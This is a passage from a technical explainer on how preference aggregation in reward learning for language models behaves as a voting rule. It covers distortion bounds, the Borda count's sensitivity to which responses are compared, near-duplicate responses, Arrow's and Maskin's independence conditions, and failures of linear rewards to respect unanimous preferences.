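when there are many possible responses. Their proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. For η = 5, suppose 2.5% of annotators have utility 1 for response a and 0 for everything else. The rest have utility 0 for a and 0.01 for everything else. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no method can identify a, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response.

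One method achieves this limit exactly. It is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well in comparisons as any alternative model. The proof rests on an inequality for utilities between 0 and 1,

P(y≻z) − 1/2 ≤ η(ū(y)/4 − ℓū(z)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

which comes from bounding the logistic curve with straight lines. Let z be the response with the highest average utility. If y wins at least half of the judgments against z, the left side is at least zero, so ū(z)/ū(y) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals K(η). Nash learning guarantees such a result on average over the responses its model produces.

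A Borda winner only has to do well on average against D, so it may lose to z. Gölz and colleagues therefore apply the inequality twice and get an upper bound of K(η)². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves an upper bound of 2K(η), which is smaller when η is above about 3.8. The last column below uses the smaller of the two bounds.

| η | Chance of picking a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Nash learning | Borda, at most |
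|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

As η approaches zero, both columns approach 1, so no average utility is lost in the limit. For large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η, twice that of Nash learning. Alipour and Goyal show that Copeland's rule has the same upper bound of 2K(η) and nearly the same lower bound, so training on majority labels gives no better guarantee. They also show that a rule has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 if it always picks a single winner from win rates rounded to a fixed precision. Nash learning can do better because it can randomize between responses.

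These are worst cases, and distortion can be much lower on ordinary data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on people's ratings of four coffees, after training on one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning's distortion averaged 1.28. They reduced this to 1.08 with a method that can give different groups different responses. As the amount of data grows, the method guarantees distortion of at most K(η) for every group simultaneously.

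Distortion also depends on where we set zero utility. In the cover-letter example, suppose utility falls linearly from 1 at a squared distance of 0 to 0 at a squared distance of 225. Average utility is then 0.78 at M and 0.67 at A, so if we choose A instead of M, the ratio of the best average utility to the one we get is 1.17. If utility reaches 0 only at 900, to allow for much worse replies, the ratio for the same mistake is 1.03.

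The penalty for straying from the starting model can make reward training much worse. Suppose η is 10 and D draws response *c* at least 99.995% of the time, and otherwise draws *a* and *b* equally often. For 0.02% of annotators, *b* has utility 1 and the other responses have utility 0. For the other 99.98%, *c* has utility 1, *a* has 0.1 and *b* has 0. Then *b* beats *c* 0.025% of the time and *a* beats *c* 0.022% of the time, so *b* gets a higher reward than *a*. If the starting model almost never produces *c* and the penalty keeps *c* rare, training favors *b*, even though its average utility is 1/500 that of *a*.

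Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that the distortion of reward training can grow exponentially with η under such a constraint. Nash learning still guarantees K(η) relative to the best model that stays equally close to the starting model. The examples require D to differ greatly from the starting model's responses, and the paper leaves open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

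### What it takes to recover the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is the natural target for a single model. Adding a constant, such as 100, to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, so even perfect data about everyone's choices can't reveal the constant. It doesn't affect which response has the highest average utility, but it can affect which is best for the worst-off person or which has the highest product of utilities. They prove that, under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of utilities rank responses the same way regardless of these constants, and they see no good reason in most cases to weight people unequally.

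Recovering the average requires knowing something about who made each judgment. The least demanding method in their paper links pairs of judgments by the same annotator. If Δ is the average of the annotators' gaps η(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z)) and V is the variance of those gaps, then

P(y≻z) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½σ″(Δ)V

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary training leaves out the last term. Linked judgments make it possible to estimate V and correct for it, at least approximately.

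This correction would not distinguish the two populations of five. If each person judges y against z twice, with independent mistakes, both judgments favor y 29% of the time in either population. The rate would be 25% if all five people were indifferent, so we can tell from linked pairs that people differ, but not which response is better on average. Three judgments per person would distinguish the populations, because all three would favor y 19.7% of the time in the first and 17.3% in the second.

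A more demanding method is to have one annotator of each type judge every pair and to train only on the unanimous pairs. Under the logistic model, the odds that a unanimous verdict favors y are the product of the types' odds, e^(ηΣᵢ(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z))), so they depend only on the sum of the utility gaps. For M against P at η = 0.1, pooled judgments favor P, but 99% of unanimous verdicts favor M. However, only 3% of verdicts are unanimous at η = 0.1, compared with 24% at η = 0.01. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly on data labeled by every type and reliably finds the optimum must discard every pair on which the annotators disagree.

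One test of this method used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous judgments raised the reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs. Getting these labels required repeatedly sampling judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

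Developers can avoid discarding data by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons. This requires knowing each annotator's type and storing several models. Other kinds of data might also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each annotator, or one choice of the best of three responses, can identify how preferences are distributed. How long annotators take to choose may also indicate how strongly they prefer one response, and developers can record this without asking extra questions.

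## How much do the compared responses decide the winner?

The agenda affects both majority votes and reward training. In a sequence of majority votes among M = (4,3), P = (0,3) and Q = (2,0), the order decides the result. P beats M, Q beats P and M beats Q, so whichever response enters last wins. Order doesn't matter in reward training, because the Bradley–Terry loss is a sum over comparisons. The result depends instead on which responses annotators compare and how often, that is, on D.

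With comparisons spread evenly over the whole plane, the reward peaks at M, but a language model's samples are usually more concentrated.

### One extra response can choose the winner

If D draws only M, P and Q, each equally often, they tie on Borda score and get the same reward. Adding a fourth response breaks the tie, and which of the three wins depends on the response added. In this table, D draws all the responses equally often.

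| Added response | M's win rate against it | P's | Q's | Borda score of M | Of P | Of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (8,8) | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.458 |
| (−6,6) | 67% | 100% | 67% | 0.542 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| (1,−2) | 67% | 33% | 100% | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.625 |

Every group ranks (8,8) below M, (−6,6) below P, and (1,−2) below Q, so none of the three added responses is a sensible choice. Adding any one of them still changes the winner. A majority winner is harder to displace, because a new response has to beat it to do so.

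With (8,8) in the comparisons, M's fitted reward is 0.36 above P's. In the next stage of training, at β = 5, that gap multiplies the odds of M relative to P by about six.

We can work out why an added response has this effect. Suppose annotator i prefers y to z. Then y beats everything that z beats in that annotator's ranking, and it also beats z and the responses ranked between them. Averaging over n annotators gives

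Borda(y) − Borda(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ [Dᵢ(y,z) + ½D(y) + ½D(z)]

where sᵢ is 1 if annotator i prefers y and −1 if annotator i prefers z, and Dᵢ(y,z) is the probability that D draws a response that i ranks between the two.

Without a fourth response, groups A and C rank nothing between P and M, so each contributes 1/3 to P's side. Group B ranks Q between M and P, so it contributes 2/3 to M's side, and P and M tie. Adding (8,8) as the fourth response puts M ahead, because group B ranks it between M and P as well. Adding (−6,6) instead puts P ahead, because group C ranks it between P and M. Annotators who rank the new response above both P and M, or below both, don't change the margin between them.

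Feld and Grofman give a general method for manipulating a Borda count. To help x against y, a manipulator adds alternatives against which x's margin is much larger than y's. The new alternatives may lose to both x and y, or even beat both, since only the difference in margins matters. They conclude that people should use the Borda count only when the set of alternatives is unambiguously defined. The set of possible replies to a prompt doesn't meet this condition.

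The added response can decide the winner even when it is rare. If D draws (8,8) with probability ε and splits the rest equally among the other three, M's lead over P is ε/3, so with unlimited data M wins for any positive ε. At ε = 1%, though, the lead is only a third of a percentage point, and chance errors in a real dataset could easily outweigh it.

### Cutting off part of the range

M, P and Q form a majority cycle, which may explain why small changes decide between them. But D can also override a clear majority. Suppose replies vary only in length, and five annotators want a length of 0, three want 10 and one wants 15. The majority winner is 0, because five of the nine annotators rank it first.

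As before, the Borda winner is the response with the lowest inverse Borda count, which the table gives as a total over all annotators.

| Lengths that D covers evenly | Total for length 0 | Total for length 10 | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole line | 90 | 110 | 0 |
| 0 to 15 only | 60 | 55 | 10 |

The five annotators at 0 prefer any length between −10 and 10 to a length of 10. Removing the negative lengths removes half of that range, and with it many comparisons that length 10 would have lost. Fewer of length 0's rivals are removed, so its total falls less. Feld and Grofman describe the general pattern, in which the Borda winner moves away from the excluded region.

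The paper's example has four, two and one annotators at the same three positions and gives length 10 as the restricted winner. But with those numbers, lengths 0 and 10 tie at 45. With five, three and one annotators, 10 wins outright.

If 0 is the shortest possible reply, the restricted case is also the more realistic one, because no replies exist on the other side of the majority's favorite. A reward trained on evenly spread comparisons then favors longer replies than most annotators want.

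### Samples clustered around the current model

Developers usually collect comparisons of the current model's own responses, which tend to resemble each other. We can derive the effect for responses on a line, assuming that annotators make no mistakes, data is unlimited and training can set each reward freely. Let the ideal points have a standard normal distribution, so the majority winner is 0, and let D be normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

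A response y below an opponent z wins the votes of everyone whose ideal point is below the midpoint, a share Φ((y + z)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If y is above z, it wins the remaining votes instead. With f as the density of D and φ as the normal density, setting the derivative of y's average win rate to zero gives

f(y)(2Φ(y) − 1) = ½ ∫ sgn(z − y) φ((y + z)/2) f(z) dz

where sgn(z − y) is 1 if z is above y and −1 if it is below. The right side is the gain from moving y up toward the cluster of opponents, which moves the midpoints up and wins more votes. The left side is the cost of passing an opponent on the way, because y then has the smaller share of the votes against it. The two sides are equal at y ≈ 0.76, which is the peak of the reward.

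The response 0.76 wins 81% of its comparisons against samples from D, while 0 wins only 69%. In a direct vote, 0 would beat 0.76 by 65% to 35%. The peak depends on how widely D spreads:

| Standard deviation of D | Peak of the reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.08 |

A narrow D thus keeps the peak near the current model, but on the side that the majority prefers. More rounds of comparisons can move the peak further in that direction. If the developer moves the model to 0.76 and samples around it with the same spread, the next peak is at about 0.55. In practice the peak is hard to locate, because fewer than 1% of the samples in the first round fall below 0.76.

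### Where repeated local rounds lead

In a plane, repeated rounds need not lead to the peak that evenly spread comparisons would give. Suppose that the samples form a small round cloud, such as a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, centered on the current response c. Suppose also that annotators always pick the nearer of two responses, however small the difference. Over such short distances, annotator i prefers whichever response lies farther in the direction of xᵢ, which is the unit vector

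eᵢ = (xᵢ − c)/‖xᵢ − c‖

For a small step δ from the center, the average win rate is therefore

Borda(c + δ) ≈ ½ + k · (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ·δ

where k is a positive constant that depends on the size of the cloud. The reward rises fastest in the direction Σᵢ eᵢ. This is also the direction in which the sum of the distances to the ideal points falls fastest.

If the developer moves the model a small step in that direction and repeats the process, the model approaches the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the annotators. For the three groups, this point is about (2.09, 2.25). It is closer to group A than the mean is, because every annotator pulls equally on the median at any distance, whereas distant annotators pull harder on the mean.

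The shape of the cloud also affects the winner. If the samples vary twice as much in length as in bluntness, the same derivation leads to doubling all lengths, taking the geometric median, and then halving the length of the result. For the three groups, this gives about (3.20, 1.44), a shorter and blunter reply.

Annotators' mistakes also change where repeated rounds lead. If annotators follow the logistic model from the previous section and the compared responses differ little enough in utility, the pooled win rate depends on average utility, and repeated rounds move toward the mean.

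| Comparisons | Annotators | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the plane | No mistakes | (4, 3) |
| Repeated rounds, round cloud | No mistakes | (2.09, 2.25) |
| Repeated rounds, lengths vary twice as much | No mistakes | (3.20, 1.44) |
| Repeated rounds, tight cloud of either shape | Logistic mistakes | (4, 3) |

At the geometric median, a step of 0.1 changes group B's utility by at most about 2, so the linear approximation for replies 0.1 apart holds only when η is well below 0.5. Annotators who notice every small difference lead the model toward the geometric median, and those who choose almost at random between replies that close lead it toward the mean.

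### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in different words. Each version counts as a separate opponent, so adding versions changes D. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in a sample reflects how developers generate and filter responses as much as what people prefer.

Suppose half of the draws from {M, P, Q} are copies of M, a quarter are P and a quarter are Q. P beats M, so P's Borda score rises to 0.542, while M stays at 0.5 and Q falls to 0.458. Copies of M therefore help P, just as copies of P help Q and copies of Q help M. If training then leads the model to produce mostly P, a new round of comparisons will favor Q, and a later round dominated by Q will favor M. The model could keep moving around the cycle even if annotators' preferences stayed the same.

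Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard loss is sensitive to copies even when annotators sometimes make mistakes. In their example with three responses, *a* beats *b* in 64% of all annotators' judgments, *b* beats *c* in 64%, and *c* beats *a* in 55%. Adding an exact copy of *c* changes the winner.

| | Average win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
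| *a* | 53% | 51% |
| *b* | 50% | 54% |
| *c* (and its copy) | 47% | 48% |

The copy adds a second comparison that *b* usually wins and *a* usually loses. A developer can find and merge exact copies. Paraphrases are harder to handle, because the developer would have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as one.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore define *robustness to approximate clones*. An algorithm has this property if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes every reward by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two responses nearly equal rewards. To achieve this, they weight each compared response y by w(y), the share of a chosen reference space whose nearest compared response is y. Each comparison of y with z counts in proportion to w(y)w(z), and the rewards rank responses by their weighted average win rates.

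In one of their illustrations, the reference space is a unit square and the compared responses are three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9,1), close to the last corner, reduces that corner's weight to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395. The two have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the corner's original 0.375, and the other weights barely change.

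Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on replies to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the replies and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, while the average rewards stayed about the same with the weighted loss. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they caution that it doesn't show how common the problem is in real datasets.

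The weights make the reward depend less on D by making it depend on the reference space. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer still has to choose that space, how to represent responses numerically, and how to measure distance. M, P and Q show how much the choice of space can matter. Suppose the developer uses either the triangle ABC or a square in which bluntness and length both run from −12 to 12.

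| Reference space | Weight of M | Of P | Of Q | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle ABC | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 | P |
| Square around A | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | Q |

M is the nearest of the three to most points in the triangle, so its large weight helps P. The square contains many short and gentle replies, and P or Q is nearest to those. The annotators and the three responses are the same in both cases.

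If the compared responses cover the reference space densely, the weighted loss approximates evenly spread comparisons and has the same drawbacks. In the example with lengths of 0, 10 and 15, the peak is at 10 if the reference space runs from 0 to 15, but at 0 if the space is much wider. A representation with many dimensions can also give minorities more influence over length, as evenly spread comparisons do when replies vary in qualities nobody disagrees about.

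### Pairs that annotators compare at unequal rates

As the case of J, K and L showed, the reward may not follow the Borda order if D does not supply the two responses in each pair independently. Among M, P and Q, each response loses to exactly one of the others, and if the data leave out one pair, the response that loses that comparison gets the highest reward. If annotators never compare M with P, for example, the other two comparisons put M above Q and Q above P. M's reward is then 1.39 above P's, which predicts that 80% of annotators prefer M to P, but only 33% do. Similarly, P comes first without the comparison between P and Q, and Q comes first without the one between Q and M.

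Less extreme differences have a similar effect. If annotators compare M with P half as often as they compare the other two pairs, M's reward is 0.17 above Q's, and Q's is 0.17 above P's.

*Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, warns that developers may collect extra comparisons of certain types of response, such as long or controversial ones. It makes this point about direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same issue arises with a learned reward.

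The chapter adds that the result depends on which annotators judge which pairs. For example, if half of the judgments of M against P came from group B, and a quarter each from groups A and C, M would win 50% of those judgments instead of 33%. M would then have the highest Borda score even if the groups contributed equally to all other comparisons. This problem can arise when particular teams judge particular types of response. Assigning pairs to annotators at random avoids it.

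### Should the other responses matter?

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued for a condition that rules out all of these effects. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires the group's ranking of y and z to depend only on how each person ranks y against z. Around 1950, Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, any rule that satisfies IIA and always produces a consistent ranking must either give one person complete control or sometimes ignore a unanimous preference. Majority rule satisfies IIA but can produce cycles, so the winner can depend on the order in which alternatives are put to a vote. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates IIA, so adding or removing an alternative can change how the others are ranked.

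Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that IIA is too strict. The main justification for IIA is that it prevents *spoilers*, candidates in an ordinary election who have no chance of winning but take first-place votes from a similar candidate and cause someone else to win. The Borda count also violates IIA, but a third alternative affects its comparison of two others only to the extent that people rank it between them. Maskin considers that placement useful evidence of how strongly people prefer one of the two to the other.

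Suppose a person's utilities for x, y and z are three numbers, r > t > s, and that every assignment of the numbers to the alternatives is equally likely. If z is between x and y, the gap between x and y is r − s. If z is below both, the gap is r − t, and if z is above both, it is t − s, so the gap is largest when z is in between.

Maskin therefore proposes *modified IIA*, which lets the group's ranking of x and y depend on which of the two each person prefers and how many alternatives that person ranks between them. The modified condition still rules out spoilers. The Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies it along with several conditions that nearly all voting rules meet, such as treating all voters alike and all alternatives alike.

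Maskin's result also depends on one of the other conditions, which requires that if separate groups each produce the same strict ranking, the top alternative in that ranking also comes first when the groups combine. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy modified IIA and most of the usual conditions but are far from the Borda count. So modified IIA alone does not single out Borda. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers by requiring that small changes in voters' preferences have limited effects.

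The argument has two weaknesses as a defense of reward training. First, it treats all alternatives alike, while D gives more weight to responses the model produces more often. The effect of an intermediate response therefore depends on its probability under D, and a paraphrase can make a preference look stronger without adding evidence about it.

Second, the inference about strength holds only on average. Maskin's assumption about equally likely assignments is reasonable if responses are independent draws from D, but particular responses can still mislead. Group B ranks (8,8) between M and P, which correctly suggests a strong preference, since the group would lose 80 units of utility if M were replaced by P. Group C ranks (−6,6) between P and M, but it would gain only 16 units from the same switch. Adding (−6,6) exaggerates this weaker preference and makes P win.

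Even with a correct inference about each person, we would not know how to compare people. Maskin notes that under the Borda count, one person who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two people who rank y one place above x. None of the conditions includes a comparison between people, but together they imply this one.

### Annotators who misreport

As in the color example, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose M, P, Q and (8,8) are drawn equally often. M wins if all annotators answer honestly, but groups A and C both prefer P to M. Now suppose three quarters of the annotators in those two groups claim to prefer (8,8) to M.

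| | Honest answers | Three quarters of A and C lie | All of A and C lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| P | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Q | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| (8,8) | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.542 |

The lie makes P win, although every annotator actually prefers M to (8,8). It is also risky, because if everyone in groups A and C told the same lie, (8,8) would tie for first place even though both groups consider it much worse than M.

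Maskin cites a result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that with three alternatives, nobody can gain by lying under the Borda count if every ranking that people hold or report comes from a single cycle, such as Q–P–M, P–M–Q and M–Q–P (the rankings of groups A, C and B). But annotators who judge separate pairs can give any combination of answers, so they aren't limited to those three rankings.

Maskin argues that asking annotators how strongly they feel would give them more reason to lie. When people simply choose between two alternatives, they have no reason to lie, but if they also reported how strongly they felt, they could gain by exaggerating.

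How much annotators misreport probably depends on who they are. A contractor who sees one pair at a time can do little to plan such a lie and has little reason to try. An organized group that submits feedback on a public chatbot could have both the means and a motive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists strategic manipulation and guarantees of honest reporting among the unsolved problems for learned voting rules.

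## What changes when the reward sees only some features of a response?

The Borda result assumed that training can set each response's reward separately. A real reward model first turns a response y into a list of numbers, its *features* φ(y), and computes the reward from those numbers alone. In a simple version that Halpern and colleagues describe, φ(y) comes from a pretrained language model, and developers train only a weighted sum of the features,

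r(y) = θ·φ(y)

Developers often train φ as well, but the effects are easiest to see when it is fixed. Because all responses share the weights θ, the model can score responses that nobody has compared, but the rewards may no longer follow the Borda order.

### A reward with no peak inside the space

Suppose the features are just bluntness and length, the two coordinates of the cover-letter replies. A linear reward increases in the direction of θ, so its highest value is always at the edge of the allowed responses, even if every ideal point is well inside. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example with three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle response first.

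Which edge wins depends on the comparisons. Suppose annotators follow the logistic model, with η small enough that their choice probabilities are almost linear in utility. Under squared distances, the difference in average utility between y and z is

ū(y) − ū(z) = 2(x̄ − (y + z)/2)·(y − z)

where x̄ is the mean ideal point. For this one pair, the weights 2η(x̄ − (y + z)/2) would fit the win rate. But a single θ has to serve every pair, and the midpoints differ. If D is symmetric around its center c, the deviations of the midpoints from c cancel, and the best fit is

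θ = 2η(x̄ − c)

The reward therefore increases in the direction from the center of the compared responses to the mean ideal point, M = (4,3) for the three groups, and keeps increasing past it. If bluntness and length can each range from 0 to 12, any corner can have the highest reward, depending on where the center is.

| Center of D | Direction of θ | Highest-reward reply |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | (−2, −3) | (0, 0) |
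| (2, 6) | (2, −3) | (12, 0) |
| (6, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 12) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (12, 12) |

The annotators are the same in every row. In the last row, the reward is higher for (12,12) than for M, although all three groups prefer M. A small step from c in the direction of θ is still an improvement, but going too far in that direction can do harm. A linear reward therefore does little harm if the penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the compared responses.

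### Adding squared terms

One more feature, ‖y‖², is enough to restore a peak. The reward becomes

r(y) = θ·y − b‖y‖²

and, if b is positive, it is highest at θ/(2b). Average utility has exactly this form, because −‖y − xᵢ‖² expands to 2xᵢ·y − ‖y‖² plus a constant. With the same nearly linear annotators, training finds θ = 2ηx̄ and b = η, so the peak is at M wherever D is centered. Chen and colleagues read the standard loss itself as an ideal-point model, in which a difference in rewards stands in for a difference in distances.

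The location of this peak also determines whether the reward agrees with unanimous preferences. If b is positive and the peak is in the convex hull of the ideal points, the reward is a weighted average of the annotators' utilities, up to scale, so it is higher for y than for z whenever every annotator prefers y. If the peak is outside the hull, every annotator prefers the nearest point in the hull to the peak, but that point gets a lower reward. If b is zero or negative, some distant reply that every annotator dislikes gets a higher reward than M.

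Samples from one model may not contain enough information to estimate b. Moving 0.1 units from (2,2) toward M raises average utility by about 0.44: the slope adds 0.45 and the curvature subtracts 0.01. If the compared replies are all that close together, the data determine the direction to move much more precisely than how far to move.

### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

A linear reward is a poor match for Euclidean annotators, but it can also go wrong when every annotator's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, everyone can prefer y to z while the best-fitting linear reward ranks z higher. This cannot happen with free scores, because y would have the higher Borda score.

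In a small example, four replies vary in length and in clarity, which is scored out of 100. Two thirds of annotators want longer replies and one third want shorter ones, but everyone wants clarity. Each extra 100 words raises utility by 1 for the first group and lowers it by 1 for the second. Each point of clarity raises utility by 0.04 for the first group and by 0.02 for the second. The first group ranks the replies W, X, Y, Z, and the second ranks them Y, Z, X, W.

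| Reply | Words | Clarity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 600 | 90 | 0.83 |
| X | 500 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Y | 100 | 41 | −0.009 |
| Z | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Everyone prefers Y to Z because the two are equally long and Y is slightly clearer. But if annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the best linear fit adds 0.257 per 100 words and subtracts 0.009 per point of clarity, so Z gets the higher reward.

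The negative weight on clarity comes from the disagreement about length. Annotators split two to one on each of the other five pairs, whether the replies differ by 100 words or by 500. A linear reward that used only length would have to make the reward gap five times as large for a 500-word difference as for a 100-word difference. The long replies happen to be clearer, so a penalty on clarity narrows the gaps between long and short replies without changing the gap between W and X. Only the comparison of Y with Z tests clarity separately from length, and their one-point difference is too small to affect the loss much.

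If Y's clarity were 45, the weight on clarity would turn positive and the reversal would disappear. With Y's actual clarity, the reward reverses only a slight preference among the original replies, but it can reverse strong ones when it is used to score new replies. A 100-word reply with a clarity of 90 would get −0.45, the lowest reward of all, even though everyone much prefers it to Y and Z.

Ge and colleagues use six responses, three at (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0) and a near-copy of each. The copy of (0,0) is at (−ε, δε), where δ is less than 1. The proof gives one group equal weights on the two features, but such a group would prefer (0,0) to its copy. Nasipuri and colleagues note a correctable error of this kind in the proof. The proof works if that group's weight on the second feature is more than 1/δ times its weight on the first, because the group then prefers the copy.

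The same paper proposes a voting rule that avoids the problem. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This requires at least one linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, which the paper guarantees by assuming that every annotator's ranking comes from a linear utility.

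Real preferences may not meet that assumption, so Nasipuri and colleagues tested linear rewards on data from a deliberation experiment. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 questions and represented each statement by 768 features. A linear reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences on the same comparisons it was fitted to.

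Their alternative chooses the weights by linear programming to limit these reversals directly, which reduced the figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. Because it uses the same features, most of the reversals must come from how the Bradley–Terry fit weights them, not from what a linear reward can express. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to new questions.

### Larger models and more balanced comparisons

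A more flexible reward does not by itself guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of its parameters.

Both proofs use enough responses to exhaust the model's flexibility. For a polynomial of degree k, they need k(k + 1) + 2 responses, two of which are nearly identical. Two groups agree on how to rank these two responses but disagree about every other pair. The positions of the other responses force the fitted polynomial to slope the wrong way near the two similar ones, so it reverses the only preference the groups share.

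The number of responses used to produce the failure grows with the model. Four are enough for a linear reward, and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. The construction for neural networks uses 27 responses for a hidden layer of width 2 and about 1.5 million for width 100. These numbers are sufficient but may not be the minimum. Still, such precise arrangements seem less plausible in real data as models grow. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to transformers, the architecture of current language models, but they have not proved it.

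Their other approach is to change the comparisons. For linear annotators, a vote between y and z depends only on the direction of φ(y) − φ(z), but the loss also depends on its length. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the weights to a budget. Large rewards increase the loss when annotators disagree, so the weights stay limited and mainly fit comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. In the example, the 400- and 500-word differences mostly determine the weights.

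A linear reward provably respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses nobody compared, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space uniformly and have the same length. The proof also requires that at least two annotators want different things, so that a finite best fit exists.

The proof uses the symmetry of uniform directions, which makes each annotator's loss depend only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights. Suppose every annotator likes a change in direction x, but that change does not raise the reward under θ. Then we can turn θ toward x, keeping its length fixed, in a way that reduces its angle to every annotator's weights. This lowers every annotator's loss, so θ was not the best fit.

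Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with uniform directions but unequal lengths in which unanimity fails. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, rescaling alone makes the weight on clarity positive, because the one-point difference between Y and Z then counts as much as any other.

Covering all directions is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collecting more of them, but they have no guarantee for a finite dataset. Whether coverage is uniform also depends on how the developer measures features. Stretching the clarity axis changes which set of directions is uniform, even though every annotator's preferences stay the same. Developers face a similar choice of reference space when they weight responses to reduce the influence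 of near-copies. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether the feature space has any natural measure to balance against.

Even uniform comparisons don't make the reward follow majorities. If two groups have different weights, a strict majority rule would adopt the larger group's weights entirely, so a group that shrank from 51% to 49% would lose all its influence on the result. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable. Unanimity is easier to defend, but it rarely applies when there are many annotators. It matters more in Hollender and Kraiczy's intended application, where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one response can easily be better on all of them.

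### Features that hide disagreement

So far, the features have described every difference that annotators care about, but they can also leave some out. If φ(y) = φ(z), responses y and z must get the same reward, regardless of which one annotators prefer. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart analyze how this affects the loss.

Their starting point is the *excess loss*, which is how much worse the reward model does than a predictor that knows every pooled win rate. Let p̃(y,z) be the average win rate over all pairs that the features cannot distinguish from y and z. The excess loss is then exactly the sum of two terms:

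- the *embedding loss*, the average divergence between the true win rates P(y≻z) and the averaged rates p̃(y,z)
- the *agreement cost*, the average divergence between p̃(y,z) and the reward model's predictions σ(r(y) − r(z))

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the two possible outcomes of each comparison. The embedding loss measures the information the features discard, and the agreement cost measures how badly one number per response fits the information that remains.

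Their main example is a cycle of three responses like M = (4,3), P = (0,3) and Q = (2,0), where P beats M, Q beats P and M beats Q, each by two to one. A 2/3 win rate requires a reward gap of log 2, so r(P) − r(M), r(Q) − r(P) and r(M) − r(Q) would have to add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. But these gaps add up to zero for any reward, so no reward can match all three win rates, however detailed its features are.

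Suppose the features include only length. M and P both have length 3, so they become one option. M gets 67% of the votes against Q and P gets 33%, so the merged option ties with Q. The averaged rates contain no cycle, and giving every reply the same reward fits them perfectly. The table shows both terms for this cycle and for A, B and C, when D draws the three replies equally often and the reward is fitted as well as possible.

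| Replies | Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, P, Q | Length | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| M, P, Q | Length and bluntness | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| A, B, C | Length | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
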